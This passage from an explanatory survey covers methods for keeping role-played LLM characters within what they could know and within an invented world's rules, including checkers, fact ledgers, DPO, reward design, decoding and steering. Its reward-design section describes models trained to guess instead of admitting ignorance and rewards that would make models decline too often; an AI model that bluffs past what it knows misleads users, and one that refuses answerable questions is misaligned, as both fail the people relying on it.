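A check for truth can also pass things that the character shouldn't know. When an interviewer asked Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, how he built a Kryptonite suit to fight Superman, RoleFact's final reply included the statement that "Kryptonite is from the DC Universe, not Marvel." This is correct, but no character in a Marvel film should know it. SGR doesn't test whether a reply goes beyond what the character could know either, because it assumes that characters know about scenes they did not attend.

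### Precision and informativeness

Precision has to be read alongside the amount of information in the replies, because a character who answers every question with "I couldn't tell you" makes no false claims. A higher threshold removes more errors about later events, but it also removes more correct details. Sadeq and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6 because it gave the best precision on adversarial and open-ended questions and a reasonable compromise on the other measures.

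They also tried a stricter method that removed everything the retrieved scenes did not support. On adversarial questions, GPT-3.5 made 2.8 supported claims per reply with this method, compared with 3.7 with RoleFact. Its precision was also lower, at 0.65, possibly because the rewrite removed correct claims while some false ones survived. On a seven-point scale, human raters found the two methods about equally accurate (6.0 and 6.1), but gave the stricter one 4.3 for sounding like the character, compared with 5.3 for RoleFact.

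RoleFact's advantage over the strict method comes from knowledge stored in the model. Hiding the names in the prompts cut its precision from 0.72 to 0.56, below the 0.61 that GPT-3.5 achieved with names and no checking. Removing the retrieved scenes lowered precision almost as much, to 0.58. When the names are visible, the model can recall correct lore that the search missed, both when it writes the draft and when it votes. Without the names, it presumably can't tell which story it is in, so it guesses more often.

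### A version for Tamsin

Nobody has published a story about Tamsin, so the model has no training data about her world and the vote in step 5 has no reliable basis. If the model votes no on everything her description leaves out, it will delete legitimate carry-overs like her night's sleep and her fraying ropes. If it votes yes on whatever seems plausible, it will keep those details but may also keep the sunken bar.

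The second outcome is possible even though her description contains the rule about iron. When RoleFact compares a claim with the scenes, it marks the claim only as supported or not supported. A claim that the scenes contradict therefore goes to the same vote as a claim they don't mention, and "the iron bar sank" could pass by five votes to none. This matters less in a famous story because the model's memory and the script usually match.

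For an invented setting, the checker should classify each claim as supported by the description, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. The program keeps supported claims and removes contradicted ones. If the description doesn't mention the matter, the checker doesn't vote. It answers whether people in this world would find that one of its rules excludes the claim, and whether the claim involves a person, thing or event from our world. If both answers are no, the program keeps the claim. The checker should also see only what Tamsin could have perceived, as the model playing her does when software filters its input. Otherwise, if she says there is silver in the flour barrel, the record of the scene will support the claim even though she couldn't know it. This design follows from RoleFact's weaknesses, but there are no test results for it.

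The question about rules is the hard one to check. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests whether models can detect plot holes, notes that finding a contradiction often takes knowledge the story doesn't state. Tamsin's iron anchor is an example. But the checker can't apply every real-world fact to the setting. The same paper lists "impossible events", including violations of science, as a recognised kind of plot hole, and a checker looking for those might flag the floating bar and pass the sunken one. Its instructions need to make clear that what is possible depends on the setting.

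Some false statements are also right for the character. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker for long stories can't distinguish mistakes from contradictions the author intended, such as those that set up a surprise ending. If the merchants have told Tamsin about the silver and paid her to keep quiet, "Only flour aboard, sir" is a good answer to a customs officer. One solution is to have the model mark deliberate lies in a hidden note with the draft, so the checker doesn't flag them.

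### Whether models notice knowledge errors

These checks assume that a model can recognise an error. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, tested a related ability with RoleKE-Bench, a set of 990 questions for nine well-known characters, including Isaac Newton, Cleopatra and Hermione Granger. Every question contains one error. One asks Newton whether he received his degree from Cambridge in 1663. He received it in August 1665 and would know that, so he should correct the date. Another question has him receiving his degree from Tsinghua, a Chinese university founded in 1911. He couldn't know about Tsinghua, so he should sound confused or curious. A reply that he doesn't know about it because it is after his time counts as wrong.

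GPT-4o corrected 44% of the errors about things the character knew and responded properly to 52% of those about things the character couldn't know. Llama-3-70B scored highest of the 21 models on the second kind, at 65%, but only 33% on the first. CharacterGLM, which its developers tuned for role-play, scored 17% on the first kind and 29% on the second. The paper reports an average of 60% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the first kind, but the model's scores on the four categories of question average about 47%.

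Small errors about familiar things were harder for most models. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers found that the internal activity for these questions closely resembled that for correct ones. By the same reasoning, Tamsin's checker is more likely to notice a mention of Einstein than a mistake about which landing comes first.

But RoleKE-Bench tests whether a character notices an error in a question while answering it. A separate checker that reads the finished reply has an easier task because it doesn't also have to play the character. Han and colleagues found that models recognise a knowledge boundary much more often than they stay within it while playing a character, so a checker might do better than these figures suggest.

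Zhang and colleagues' remedy, S2RD (Self-Recollection and Self-Doubt), also splits the work into separate calls. The model first restates who the character is. It then recalls three related memories without answering the question, and a search program uses them to find passages in the character's Wikipedia article. Next, the model looks for reasons to doubt the question. In the final call, it writes the answer using all of this material and a few sample answers.

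| Method | GPT-3.5, known | GPT-3.5, unknown | Llama-3-8B, known | Llama-3-8B, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play | 24% | 25% | 27% | 58% |
| Model revises its own reply | 24% | 26% | 35% | 52% |
| Sample answers | 26% | 61% | 28% | 79% |
| Retrieval | 47% | 28% | 49% | 66% |
| Retrieval and sample answers | 64% | 82% | 53% | 89% |
| S2RD | 74% | 86% | 65% | 91% |

Retrieval helped mainly with facts the character knew, while sample answers helped mainly with facts the character didn't know, probably because they show how the character would express confusion. Together, retrieval and sample answers account for most of GPT-3.5's improvement. S2RD's additional steps helped more with subtle errors. When asked about his violin lessons from his friend Karl Amenda, Llama-3-8B's Beethoven remembered them fondly, although Amenda never taught him. With S2RD, he replied that his teacher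 had been Franz Rovantini. In a smaller test on Beethoven and Julius Caesar, S2RD raised GPT-4o's score from 45% to 84% on known facts and from 72% to 100% on unknown ones.

These scores don't show how often S2RD raises false alarms, because every question contains an error. A character who doubted everything would lose no points on the unknown facts, but Tamsin would be tiresome to talk to if she doubted every true remark. Any test of a checker should include correct replies and count how many the checker rejects.

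### Checking in a separate session

In the table above, asking a model to revise its own reply barely helped GPT-3.5 and made Llama-3-8B worse at handling unknown facts. A likely reason, described in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), is that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even when they correct the identical error in somebody else's text. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted more corrections, which suggests that the models had the ability but weren't using it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average "blind spot rate" of 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning. It recommends reviewing a text in a new session that presents it as outside work, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot. Even so, a developer loses little by giving Tamsin's draft to a checker that isn't playing Tamsin and has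 no record of writing the line.

But a new session does not remove stored knowledge. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested seven models as fact-checkers. They first asked each model for repeated verdicts on a claim without evidence, then gave it evidence they had altered to support the wrong verdict. Llama3-8B kept its verdict in 30% of the cases where it had been right every time, GPT-4o-mini in 40%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56% and DeepSeek-V3 in 72%.

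The 72% result is the best of these for fact-checking real news, but it may be the worst for Tamsin, because a checker that sticks to its real-world knowledge would approve the sunken bar. Telling the checker that the evidence describes a fictional world might well help, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

An author can test whether a checker uses the rule. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) argues that correct verdicts don't prove that a model relied on the evidence, since it may have remembered the answer. The paper removes the evidence and checks whether the verdict changes. For Tamsin, the author could submit "the iron bar sank" once with the rule about iron and once without it. If the checker approves the line both times, it is ignoring the rule.

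More recent results give some reason for optimism. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn short lists of Czech and Slovak facts into sentences. Some lists were accurate, and others had names or dates swapped. Kimi K3 graded how closely the sentences followed the lists, giving averages of 4.49 out of 5 for the accurate lists and 4.44 for the altered ones. But restating a fact is easier than applying it in conversation, and many of these facts were too obscure for the models to have learned. When a model had learned the real fact, it sometimes used that instead of the listed one. For example, Llama 4 Scout dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, the real date, although its list said 2013.

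The choice of grader made more difference than altering the facts did. The gap between accurate and altered lists was three to four times as large in DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores as in Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 also gave higher scores than human graders did, by 0.35 points for accurate lists but only 0.16 for altered ones. This slight bias towards statements that are true in reality is the wrong one for Tamsin. An author should therefore mark a sample of replies by hand and choose the checker that agrees best with those marks.

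### Contradictions over a long game

A description written before the game can't include what happens during it. If Tamsin sells her lantern on one crossing, she shouldn't light it on the next. A program can track such changes in a fact ledger, a running list of what is now true in the story.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested this arrangement with NCP-Bench, which turns 100 film plots into interactive stories. One model narrates, a second plays an awkward player who tries to break the story, and a third audits every reply. The ledger starts with about 17 facts on average, and the narrator receives the current version each turn. After each reply:

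1. The auditor lists the facts that the reply adds or makes out of date.
2. It checks the reply for conflicts with the ledger and the rules of the plot, such as an alliance that must come before a betrayal. It also checks that the narrator has not ignored the player's action.
3. If it finds a conflict, a second prompt examines the evidence again. A confirmed conflict ends the game.
4. If there is no conflict, the auditor updates the ledger and the next turn begins.

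After 20 turns, only 42% of the games narrated by GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, were still free of conflict. The table shows how long games lasted and how many had each kind of conflict. A single reply can have more than one kind.

| Narrator | Average turns | Conflict with the ledger | Conflict with the plot | Player's action ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
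| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

These figures cover contradictions of every kind, and most of the examples don't involve real-world facts. In the *Alien* story, the ledger placed Captain Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator described him standing in a doorway without having moved him there. Stored knowledge probably caused some failures, such as when the narrator of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* gave Indiana Jones his famous line about snakes well before the scene that reveals his fear of them. Ma and colleagues don't report how many conflicts stored knowledge caused.

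The ledger itself may have caused one failure. In *Toy Story*, it recorded that Woody and the other toys did not yet know about Buzz Lightyear. The narrator then told the player, who was playing Woody, that nothing revealed "the presence of Buzz Lightyear". A note that a character doesn't know something puts the secret into the context, so such notes belong in the checker's copy of the ledger, not the copy given to the character's model.

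NCP-Bench is deliberately harsh, since one conflict ends the game and the narrator's instructions put advancing the plot above everything else. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's games lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but the share with a ledger conflict fell only from 60% to 56%. Adding HiAgent, a system that organises a model's memory, left that share at 59%. A human narrator showed that the task is possible by keeping the *Iron Man* story free of conflict for 100 turns, while GPT-5.2 lasted 73 and the other five models no more than four.

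The audits seem fairly reliable. Three auditing models found ledger conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of GPT-4o-mini's games, and human experts who reviewed 100 results disputed only four. That review is better evidence about false alarms than about missed conflicts.

In a real game, the program would ask for a rewrite instead of ending the story. GPT-5.2 got through 20 turns without a conflict 42% of the time. If the risk were the same on every turn, it would be about 4% per turn, since 0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42. Li and colleagues' checker caught 55% of the errors planted in long stories. If a checker caught conflicts at that rate and every rewrite was free of them, about 68% of games would reach turn 20 without a visible conflict. This rough estimate suggests that even a mediocre checker is worth having.

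A ledger can also preserve mistakes. If the checker fails to flag "the iron bar sank", the program may record that the bar is on the riverbed, and it will then flag correct replies as errors. NCP-Bench reduces this risk by instructing the auditor not to treat everything a character says as fact. Tamsin's game needs a more specific rule, because players learn much about her from what she says. The program can record that she has a brother once she mentions him, but nothing she says should override the description of her world.

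A ledger also doesn't help if nobody compares the text with it. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a game system that validates changes to its stored record of details such as the player's location, health and gold, but doesn't validate the prose the player reads. The record could be consistent even while the prose has Tamsin light a lantern she no longer owns.

### The cost of checking

RoleFact makes a separate call for each claim and each vote. With c claims, of which the scenes fail to support u, the total is

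calls = 3 + c + m × u

The 3 stands for drafting, splitting and rewriting. Anakin's reply had four claims, and the scenes did not support three of them, so the whole process would take 3 + 4 + 5 × 3 = 22 calls instead of one. The program can run many of these calls at once, but it still has to draft, split, compare, vote and rewrite in that order. S2RD needs four calls per answer, or three if the game saves the restated identity. NCP-Bench uses five per turn, one for the narrator and four for the auditor, plus another whenever it re-examines a conflict.

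Tamsin's game could manage with only three calls per reply. The first drafts the reply, the second checks all its claims together, and the third updates the ledger while the player is reading. If the draft fails the check, rewriting it takes a fourth call, and ideally a fifth checks the new version. Even when the first draft passes, the player has to wait for the check to finish, because the game can't show words as the model generates them and then take them back.

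A keyword search can reduce the number of checks. The game could send a reply to the checker only if it contains a word such as "iron", "anchor" or "moon", or a name that isn't in the description. Unlike a lorebook, this search would find the iron anchor that Tamsin brings up herself, because it covers the finished draft. It would miss "I'll let the hook down", but most small talk would skip the check and stay fast.

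Developers can also do some of the checking before anyone plays. *CharDuplex* (2026), which describes a way to build characters for spoken conversation, uses a verifier on the dialogues that will train the model. The verifier checks that the character's description or the earlier dialogue supports each claim about the role, and corrects those that fail. The developer runs these checks once, and the player doesn't have to wait for them.

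## Changing the model: training, decoding and steering

A developer who has a model's weights can change the model itself, which prompts and checkers leave as it is. Training changes the weights, decoding methods change how the software chooses a word from the model's scores, and steering methods change the numbers inside the network while it runs. Some companies let customers fine-tune their commercial models, but decoding and steering methods usually require an open-weight model.

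### Scenes that teach bewilderment

In 2023 Shao and colleagues proposed a remedy they called protective scenes, in which an inquisitive visitor keeps asking about things the character cannot know and the character shows ignorance and confusion. They had GPT-3.5 turn the biographies of nine characters into short scripts, including the characters' private thoughts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B on each character's scripts. Each character had about 1,600 scenes on average, totaling 754,000 words, and fewer than 100 of those scenes were protective.

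In one example, models playing Beethoven were asked how to write a quick sort (a standard sorting algorithm) in Python. The model trained without protective scenes answered the question. The model trained with them said it didn't understand and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT, which was only prompted to play him, said it didn't know Python but compared composing music to arranging the elements in "a sorting algorithm".

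In interviews graded by GPT-3.5, the trained characters kept out inappropriate knowledge better than two other models of the same size. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protective scenes, though, and the evidence for them is mainly examples like Beethoven's. The scenes also don't make the rest of what a character says true. The trained Beethoven said his mother had worked as a seamstress in Vienna during his early years there, but she died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

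Training each character took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs, and a game with forty characters would need forty models. Protective scenes would probably help Tamsin respond with bewilderment to questions about Einstein and smartphones, but she should be able to answer a question about iron. She knows that iron floats in her world, so her training scenes would also have to show it floating.

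### Questions that contain a false detail

In *ERABAL*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on errors much closer to the character's world than Python is to Beethoven's. Their system takes a passage from a character's biography, changes a detail and has GPT-4 write a question that assumes the altered version. If Tamsin's biography said she learned her trade from an aunt, the question might be, "Did your father ever let you steer alone?" GPT-4 then writes one reply that fits the true passage and another that accepts the false one.

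The researchers first fine-tuned models on the correct replies. They then used both replies in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another by minimising

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the correct reply and y⁻ is the wrong one, π is the probability the model now assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the correct reply gains probability relative to the wrong one.

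The table shows how accurately two models rejected questions outside the character's knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1. RoleBench is a general role-play dataset. Ditto is an earlier method that uses questions one character can answer but another can't, because they differ in era or occupation. ERABAL had to recreate Ditto's data.

| Training | Baichuan2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No role-play training | 0.72 | 0.77 |
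| RoleBench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Ditto-style questions | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ERABAL, fine-tuning only | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ERABAL, fine-tuning and DPO | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ERABAL used 16,932 dialogues and RoleBench 168,093, so the kind of dialogue evidently matters more than the amount. Scores for knowledge about the character also rose, so the models were not simply refusing more often. But GPT-4 both wrote the training data and judged the results. All the tests concerned role-play, so they didn't measure whether the models lost general knowledge.

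A more serious problem for Tamsin is that the training prompts contained only a short description of the character, without the passage each question depended on. The model therefore learned to correct mistakes from memory. This suits Harry Potter but not Tamsin, whose facts are only in her description. A version of this training for invented settings should keep the relevant passage in the prompt and include rules that contradict reality. It would probably need many examples, since the 160 that Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o barely helped with contradictory premises.

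### What a reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program scores them and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025), the score comes from a language model that estimates what percentage of a reply matches a reference reply. This enforces the setting's rules only indirectly. Suppose a bar floats in the invented setting and the reference is "It floated down to the landing". The reply "It sank by the landing" breaks the rule but shares more words with the reference than "Marlowe fished it out", which doesn't. A careful judge would notice the error, but the prompt asks for a percentage without any analysis.

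The game-character models in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a lab at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, have a simpler reward:

r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity)

Each part of the reward is 0 or 1, and a reply earns 1 overall only if it marks actions correctly, has between 1 and 100 characters of speech and doesn't closely repeat an earlier line. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's length score rose from 77 to 100 and its diversity score from 88 to 98 for characters from the target world. But the reward doesn't check facts about the setting, so "Sank like a stone. It's on the bottom by now" would earn the full reward.

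A reward can also discourage abstention. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so any guess that might be right is the better choice. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested Search-R1, a search agent trained with a reward that gave no credit for "unknown". Search-R1 abstained in under 1% of cases even when the search tool refused to answer because it held nothing relevant. With the same refusal, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained in 84% of cases on average, up from 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also hardly ever abstained, so a reward like Search-R1's may not be the only reason models fail to abstain.

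A fixed reward for every "I don't know" would make the model decline too often. If the reward were 0.6, the model would do best to decline whenever it was less than 60% sure, even when the character should know the answer, as with the fare. Role-play training has to reward "I don't know" only when the question goes beyond what the character knows, so someone must label which training questions do.

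### Putting a world into the weights

Kuaishou's developers also wanted their models to know a fictional world without a long prompt. They took 12 characters from a novel, invented 13 more, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play them in conversations with simulated players. Some players asked about the world, and others tried to trip the character up. The developers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the conversations. With LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights, the model easily learned the format and the characters' profiles but learned little of the lore.

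Full fine-tuning taught the model much more about the world but halved its score on a test of tool use, which the game also needs:

| Stage | Knowledge of the fictional world | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 1.9 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.1 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 12.6 |
| Distillation, stage 1 | 9.5 | 24.8 |
| Distillation, stage 2 | 32.9 | 24.8 |

Both scores are out of 100. The fine-tuned model could still make a single tool call fairly well, but its success rate at recognising when no available tool fitted the request fell from 80% to 9%.

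To recover the lost ability, the developers started again from the original model and used the role-play model as its teacher. In the first stage, the original model wrote replies and received a reward for each token:

rₜ = log P_teacher(yₜ) − log P_student(yₜ)

A token earns a positive reward when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. This transferred the style but very little lore, because the student almost never wrote the names and terms of the fictional world, so they could rarely be rewarded. In the second stage, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, whether or not the student had written them. This restored most of the lore without lowering the tool-use score again.

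The same obstacle would affect any attempt to reward Tamsin's model for respecting her world. If only one in a thousand of its replies says that iron floats, reinforcement learning will rarely have a correct reply to reinforce. Fine-tuning the model on examples of correct replies first would help.

The Kuaishou model's best score on the lore was only 38 out of 100. The test also measured only what the model knew about the fictional world, not whether it would use that knowledge over a conflicting real-world fact. Lore in the weights is also harder to change. If Tamsin's author decides in the second year that silver floats too, adding one line to the description is enough, but a trained model may need retraining.

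### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method that needs no training. For each token, the software runs the model twice, once with the context and once without it, and combines the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × logit with the setting − α × logit without the setting

The number α controls the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary generation. Suppose a passenger's iron bar slides overboard and the model has to complete Tamsin's line, "Don't worry, iron…" With invented scores and α = 0.5:

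| Word | With the setting | Without the setting | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| floats | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0 |
| sinks | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.1 |

Under ordinary generation, "sinks" is about 1.5 times as likely as "floats", but after the adjustment "floats" is about 2.5 times as likely as "sinks". The description had already reduced the difference in favour of "sinks" by 2.6, from 3.0 to 0.4, and the method shifts it by half that amount again. Any α above about 0.15 would make "floats" the more likely word, and α = 1 would make it nine times as likely as "sinks".

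Shi and colleagues used α = 1 when testing contexts that contradict stored knowledge. On passages with swapped names, the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that followed the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. When asked to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "Better late than early", LLaMA improved from 25.8% to 50.6%. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B already followed the swapped passages 73.0% of the time and improved only to 77.1%. Leading models of 2026 have even less room to improve on simple cases, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed nearly every lone false statement in Jeripity Venkata's test.

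The method can only strengthen changes that the description has already made to the model's scores. If "anchor" scores 3.0 after "I'll drop the" both with and without the setting, its adjusted score is still 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0. Shi and colleagues note that a context with no bearing on the next word leaves its probability unchanged. Tamsin would therefore say more reliably that iron floats but would still drop anchor, unless the model had at least begun to infer that the anchor is useless.

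### Harm to ordinary facts

A description changes the scores of many words for reasons unrelated to its rules. Tamsin's mentions boats often, so it makes words about boats more likely throughout her replies. Suppose a passenger asks what she does after the last crossing. "Sleep" scores 3.0 with or without the description, while "row" scores 2.8 with it and 1.0 without it, so ordinary generation slightly favours "sleep". With α = 0.5, "sleep" stays at 3.0 but "row" rises to 3.7. Sleeping was a legitimate carry-over from the real world, but the method now ranks it below a word that is only associated with the description.

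Shi and colleagues' results include a mild case of this. On unaltered passages, FLAN-T5 11B's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which they attribute to the model having been trained on that dataset. LLaMA-30B, which had often ignored the passages, improved from 23.8% to 34.0%.

Later variants try to adjust the scores only where necessary. *AdaCAD* (2024) chooses a new α for each token, according to how strongly the context and the stored knowledge disagree. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) favours the context for tokens it identifies as conflicting and relies more on stored knowledge for the rest. Both should do less harm where the description and reality agree. But "row" might still cause trouble, because a large change in a word's score doesn't show whether a rule or a theme caused it.

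*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) puts such methods into one formula:

q(y) ∝ P_without(y)^(1−τ) × P_with(y)^τ

Setting τ = 1 gives ordinary generation with the context, and τ = 1 + α gives context-aware decoding. A τ below 1 gives the stored answer more weight. The paper distinguishes cases where the context should correct the model, cases where the model should resist a mistaken context, and cases where the two agree and a strong contrast only disrupts the text. For Tamsin, a method that rated the real-world answer as more reliable would have the bar sink again. Her author would have to exempt the rules of the setting from that rating, while still letting her reject a passenger's made-up claims.

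If the software removes Tamsin's whole description from the second run, the contrast exaggerates her dialect and her grumbling along with the facts. To make villains more convincing, Jun and colleagues instead compared the full profile with one that lacked only the immoral traits. The score for fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral-Small.

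Removing nearly everything except personal details such as name and age gave Qwen3-8B an average role-play score of 20.2, compared with 24.8 with the selective contrast and about 21.9 with no contrast. This test concerned personality, but it suggests removing only the altered rules from Tamsin's second prompt.

Running the model twice for every token roughly doubles the computation. The software also needs the score of every candidate token, which commercial services generally do not provide.

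### Steering the internal activity

Steering methods act before the model produces any scores. A developer records the model's internal activity on two sets of prompts and uses the average difference in activity as a direction. Adding that direction to the model's internal activity during a new reply pushes it towards the behaviour associated with one of the sets.

Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, used this to make characters decline questions they shouldn't answer. For each character, they paired questions that conflict with the role with ordinary ones and computed, at each layer l,

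dˡ = (1/N) Σ (hˡ_conflict − hˡ_ordinary)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a question and N is the number of pairs. They set to zero the parts of d that varied too much between pairs. When a new question arrived, the software measured the cosine similarity between its h and the direction. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, the software changed the list:

hˡ ← hˡ + λdˡ

The number λ sets the strength of the push. The researchers call the method representation editing, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

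They compared it with prompting alone, full fine-tuning and LoRA on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the replies on nine qualities, each from 0 to 2, so these scores are not refusal rates:

| Kind of question | Prompt only | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Representation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.86 |
| About another fictional world | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
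| Contradicts the character sheet | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Contains a false detail of the story | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| About an event the character missed | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Average | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.54 |

Editing's main advantage is that it hardly lowered the score on ordinary questions, whereas both kinds of training lowered it. Training also appears to have reduced general ability more than editing did. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10, Mistral-7B scored 6.1 after full fine-tuning, 6.9 after LoRA and 7.7 with editing.

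However, the improvement over prompting is small, and more than half of it comes from one model, Qwen2-7B, whose average rose by 0.24. The other three gained 0.04 to 0.08. When five fans of the novels graded replies from Llama-3-8B, editing and full fine-tuning tied at 1.57, compared with 1.53 for prompting alone. The fans found no improvement from editing on events the character had missed.

Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests why. In the model's internal representations, questions about another fictional world are well separated from ordinary questions, but questions about events the character missed overlap with them. Questions about missed events therefore give little signal to a steering method that depends on similarity to the conflict direction. A model playing Gandalf can recognise Harry Potter as foreign but can't easily tell that Gandalf was absent from a particular farewell in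 his own story.

Steering a model towards refusal may also have side effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share part of their internal signal. Steering meant to keep Tamsin ignorant of Einstein might therefore also make her reluctant to describe a knife fight on the landing, although the paper did not test role-play.

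Making a model more willing to answer is also risky. *Role-Sensitive Neurons* (2026) identifies a group of neurons that control a model's willingness to answer independently of what it knows. Amplifying them in a model that lacked the relevant knowledge produced "unwarranted certainty".

Refusal doesn't help with the iron bar, because Tamsin should answer that question. Kong and colleagues tried steering with a direction for factual accuracy on characters who agreed with their friends' false claims and rejected their enemies' true ones. They built the direction from a neutral character's contrasting replies and applied it to Qwen1.5. The errors persisted, and the characters became more cautious and non-committal.

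The scoring explains part of this result, because two of the three error rates count a neutral reply as a mistake. But Kong and colleagues argue that neutrality is not a safe default in role-play. If Harry Potter shrugs at something Ron says, the player learns something about their friendship. A more basic problem for Tamsin is that a direction learned from real-world facts would push her towards saying that iron sinks. Her author would need pairs of replies that contrast following the setting with following reality, and a direction learned from replies about iron and the missing moon might not work for the setting's other rules.

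### A small model for one job

Training, decoding and steering methods all start from a model that already knows our world. A developer can instead give a much smaller model a narrow task. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (Munk, Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) presents DefameLM, built for a medieval game in which rivals put up insulting posters about each other. DefameLM is a version of Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,440 examples written by GPT-4o. It writes each poster from a fixed form that describes the two rivals, one or two pieces of gossip, the intended audience and the comic angle.

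The researchers stored the weights at three levels of precision, using 16, 8 or 4 bits for each number. GPT-4o judged the posters on seven criteria, including whether they stayed within the medieval world, and a poster had to meet all seven. The first author also marked 100 prompts for each version by hand:

| Model | Size | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by the human marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 98% | 92% |
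| DefameLM, 16-bit | 2.48 GB | 93% | 80% |
| DefameLM, 8-bit | 1.32 GB | 94% | 80% |
| DefameLM, 4-bit | 0.81 GB | 78% | 53% |

If a poster fails, the game can generate another. With a pass rate of p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so the 8-bit model needs 1.25 attempts by the human standard. Munk and colleagues estimate that this would take 2.6 seconds on an ordinary gaming PC. The game also needs a checker to decide which posters fail. The experiment used GPT-4o, and how to run a checker on the player's own machine remains unsolved.

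The human marker passed 95% of all the posters on the criterion that included keeping to the medieval world. This is a good result for such a small model, but Llama 3.2-1B still learned about the real world in pre-training, like any other model. DefameLM stays in its setting largely because its training examples do and because the player can't type a question about Einstein into the form.

A similar model could use a form with the weather, the fare and the next landing to write the announcements that Tamsin shouts to the bank. It couldn't hold a conversation with a passenger. Munk and colleagues expect that to need several specialised models working together. The training examples would need checking, because the small model can pick up errors from the larger model that writes them. Munk and colleagues traced some of DefameLM's recurring faults to comic angles that GPT-4o had misread, and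 found that lower precision made those faults worse.

### Training only on old text

A stricter method is to train a model from scratch on text written before a chosen date. Sturgeon and colleagues give the example of a present-day model that plays Darwin in 1882 and denies any knowledge of DNA, although it has that knowledge. A model trained only on text written up to 1882 would have no such knowledge, so no question could bring it out.

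This approach has serious drawbacks. Far less text survives from before 1882 than a modern model is trained on, so a model limited to it would probably write and reason less well. The developer also has to date every document correctly, because a modern edition of a Victorian novel may include an introduction that mentions television. The model must still learn to hold a conversation, and if a present-day model writes the practice dialogues, they can reintroduce modern facts. The model would also learn the period's errors and prejudices, which may be historically accurate but which a game's publisher might not want.

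Training a model only on text from before a certain date limits it to what a whole society knew, which is far more than one person knew. A model trained on everything printed before 1882 would know more chemistry than any Thames ferrywoman, and it could still repeat a secret from the scene's record that she shouldn't know.

No cutoff date for the training text is early enough for Tamsin, because even ancient texts assume that iron sinks. In the Bible, for example, the prophet Elisha makes an iron axe head float, and this counts as a miracle. Her author would have to produce a whole library from a world where iron floats and boatmen tie up to posts, but where nearly everything else is the same as in ours.

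## What the character should say when a question falls outside its world

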